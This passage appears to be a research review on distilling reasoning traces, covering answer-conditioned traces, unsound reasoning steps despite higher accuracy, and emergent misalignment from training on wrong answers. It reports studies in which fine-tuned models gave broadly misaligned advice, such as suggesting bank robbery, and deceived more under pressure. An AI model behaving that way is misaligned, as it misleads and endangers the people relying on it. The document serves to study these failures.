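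Having the answer in the prompt also did little harm by itself. Most of the harm came from asking the model to reason towards it. Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt but changed the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution first and state the answer only at the end, the student's score rose from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%.

That request made the model state the answer early. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces, compared with 26.6% of the ordinary ones. The student learned to answer early on test problems too, where an early answer could only be a guess. It also wrote longer traces than its counterpart and gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the counterpart.

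In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the model on only the 438 traces that gave the answer early, and it scored 64.2%. They then deleted the line in each trace that first gave the answer, typically 1.4% of the text, and the score rose to 88.8%. Training on ordinary traces for the same problems gave 94.0%. The deleted lines were true, but they came before any reasoning that could support them. This is good evidence that the order of a trace can do harm even when its content is correct.

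The experiment also separates a correct answer from a sound process. At test time a model has only the question, so it has to write from the distribution

P(trace | question)

whereas answer-conditioned traces come from

P(trace | question, answer)

A filter based only on final answers cannot tell the two apart. An ordinary wrong-answer trace has the opposite fault, because the model worked from the question alone but reached a wrong answer. Students can still learn from such traces, so an example can be useful without a right answer. The results of Lee and colleagues show that a right answer does not guarantee a useful example either. Adding wrong-answer traces from the same model to their comparison would show which fault harms learning more.

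### The same test on eight models

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. The table gives MATH-500 scores. The third column shows how much more often each model stated the answer early when the prompt contained it.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Rise in early answers (points) | Ordinary traces (%) | Answer-conditioned traces (%) |
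|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 26.2 | 89.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 26.6 | 94.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 20.8 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 17.9 | 92.2 | 74.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 11.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 11.0 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 9.3 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | −0.2 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

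Models that more often stated the answer early when they could see it also lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. Eight models is a small sample, but the researchers predicted some of the losses before training. They predicted that Llama-Nemotron-8B would lose 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6. A developer could therefore screen a model by reading a sample of its traces.

A rising score can mislead. Answer-conditioned traces raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 79.6% to 82.4%, so a developer who tried nothing else would have counted them as a success. Ordinary traces raised it to 89.7%, so the gain from answer-conditioned traces was only 28% as large.

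The choice of test also matters. The two Qwen3-8B students did about equally well on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (54.8% and 54.0%) and a graduate-level science test (37.6% and 40.2%), so running only these tests would not have revealed a 27-point loss on AIME. Lee and colleagues think these tests need little derivation. The untrained model may also have answered without much reasoning, since its scores of 54.9% and 41.9% were low for Qwen3-8B.

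Developers usually give hints only for the problems a model fails. When Lee and colleagues did this, 46% of the traces were answer-conditioned, and Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% instead of 95.2%.

### Better answers with worse steps

Accuracy can also rise while a model's reasoning gets worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model. The medical questions came from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam.

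To audit the steps, the researchers took one trace for each of 1,273 test questions and split it into steps by a fixed rule. They gave a third model, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, with instructions to ignore the step's tone and judge only the facts. The model labelled each step correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rates exclude the uncertain steps.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
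|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Wrong steps, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Wrong steps, questions both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better. The training clearly succeeded by the usual measures, but a larger share of the model's steps was wrong after training, even on the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly.

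The error rate in that last row rose mainly because the trained model wrote fewer correct steps. The average trace went from about 6.2 correct steps to 3.8, while wrong steps rose by less, from about 1.8 to 2.3.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge, but the direction of the change is more reliable. GLM-4-32B, a smaller model, marked 9.7% of steps wrong before training and 17.3% after, figures that are low partly because it marked most steps uncertain. When Kimi judged steps from 500 of the questions without seeing the correct answers, the share marked wrong rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. A clinician who judged 150 steps without knowing their source marked wrong 27.4% of those from the model before training, 40.7% of those from after training, and 2.4% of those from the teacher's traces.

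After training, the majority vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions. On 123 of these, the correct option had already been the second most common among the untrained model's 64 answers, so a small shift was enough to make it the most common, as the elicitation view would predict. An explanation contains many separate claims about symptoms and mechanisms, and choosing between a few options tests hardly any of them.

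The effect was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, whose error rate rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. On grade-school science questions, where the untrained model was already right 93% of the time, the error rate barely changed. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved on both measures. Its accuracy on the medical questions rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues think the danger is greatest when a student is good enough to imitate an expert's manner but lacks the knowledge to get each claim right.

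This experiment shows that better accuracy and calibration don't guarantee sound reasoning steps, even when the training examples are fairly good. It did not test training on wrong examples, because the teacher's steps were cleaner than the student's.

### Who relies on the steps

For some uses, only the answer matters. Anyone can check a Countdown expression or a route through a maze, so a model that finds them is useful even if the steps it writes are nonsense. This also applies to a model that writes programs, if the tests cover everything the program has to do.

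A doctor reading a model's suggested diagnosis does not yet know the correct one, so the explanation is the doctor's main way to judge the suggestion. A false reason for ruling out a disease could mislead the doctor even if the suggested diagnosis is right. Students who use a model to learn mathematics also need sound steps, as does anyone who wants a proof, since a proof consists of its steps.

Developers rely on the steps too. Some monitor traces for signs of unsafe behaviour, and many use one model's traces to train the next. If they kept every medical trace with a correct answer, they would train the next model on the false claims in those traces. RL on final answers alone does not fix this, because it can raise accuracy while the traces become less valid, as happened in some of the maze experiments.

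### Wrong answers and behaviour outside the task

Wrong examples might also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

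Incorrect answers can have the same effect, including in mathematics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write correct and deliberately incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. For example, when someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The incorrect mathematical answers were mostly false explanations of methods, quite unlike long solution attempts that go wrong.

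*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case with short worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The researchers told a model to write solutions with wrong answers and then rewrite them three times, making them worse each time. Another model graded the solutions, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness. In one problem, the correct answer is 90% of 120, or 108. A solution at the mildest level sets up that calculation correctly but answers 110. A solution at the worst level takes 10% instead of 90%, uses 480 as the maximum, multiplies it by 0.5 and answers 240.

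They trained Qwen3.6-27B on each level and then asked it unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after the mildest level and more than 60% of the time after the worst. Its general capabilities barely declined, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the change.

The trained models gave answers about as wrong as their training examples, but still preferred the true answer when they had to choose from a list. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that misalignment comes from this conflict between what a model states and what it represents as true. Comparing the five levels of wrongness cannot establish that, because disbelief rises along with wrongness. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers taught models each false fact in two ways, by training them to assert it or by describing a coherent world in which it was true. The second method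 caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

Honesty can also decline after training on wrong mathematics, although the evidence is mixed. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. On one part of the test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics, but on another part it scored higher after wrong mathematics. On a separate test of deception, the model deceived in 24.0% of cases after correct mathematics, 24.3% after subtly wrong mathematics and 31.1% after severely wrong mathematics. The percentages imply about 180 cases, so the largest difference is roughly 13 answers.

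Hu and colleagues also mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When wrong answers made up 20% of the data, the model's deception rate was 26.3%, compared with 18.9% without them. Its GSM8K score was nearly the same, 82.0% with the wrong answers and 81.5% without, so the difference in honesty did not show up in its accuracy.

### Deliberate errors and honest mistakes

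In all these experiments, someone had asked a model to be wrong. A wrong-answer trace usually comes from a failed attempt at a correct answer. This difference may matter, because when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, some of whom give bad advice. Training on bad advice strengthens those characters, along with their other traits. The researchers found an internal feature in GPT-4o that they associate with a "toxic persona". Amplifying it caused misalignment, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the trained models. If they are right, training on honest mistakes should do less harm, because a careful solver could also make them.

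They also tested honest mistakes, using about 5,000 poor answers that people had given to mathematics questions. After they excluded versions of GPT-4o that became incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The feature was also not very active in models trained on human answers. But incoherence could set in after only 5 to 10 training steps, or a few hundred examples at the usual batch size, so the coherent versions may have learned little from the mistakes. People also wrote these answers, whereas a model writes distillation traces.

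Results vary a lot between models and training sets. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

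In their published work on wrong-answer traces, Li, Gandhi, Chandra, Yu and their respective colleagues mainly report accuracy scores, along with measures such as trace length and counts of reasoning behaviours. None of these measures honesty, calibration or safety, so the results give no evidence on whether wrong-answer traces cause emergent misalignment.

There is some indirect reason to expect less harm. The models in *Knowingly Wrong* learned to give wrong answers, but the students of Yu and colleagues evidently did not, since they solved more problems after training on wrong-answer traces. Whether that protects them is an open question, but it would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could take the 44 questions Wang and colleagues used to detect misalignment and put them to two students, one trained on a teacher's correct traces and the other on its wrong ones.
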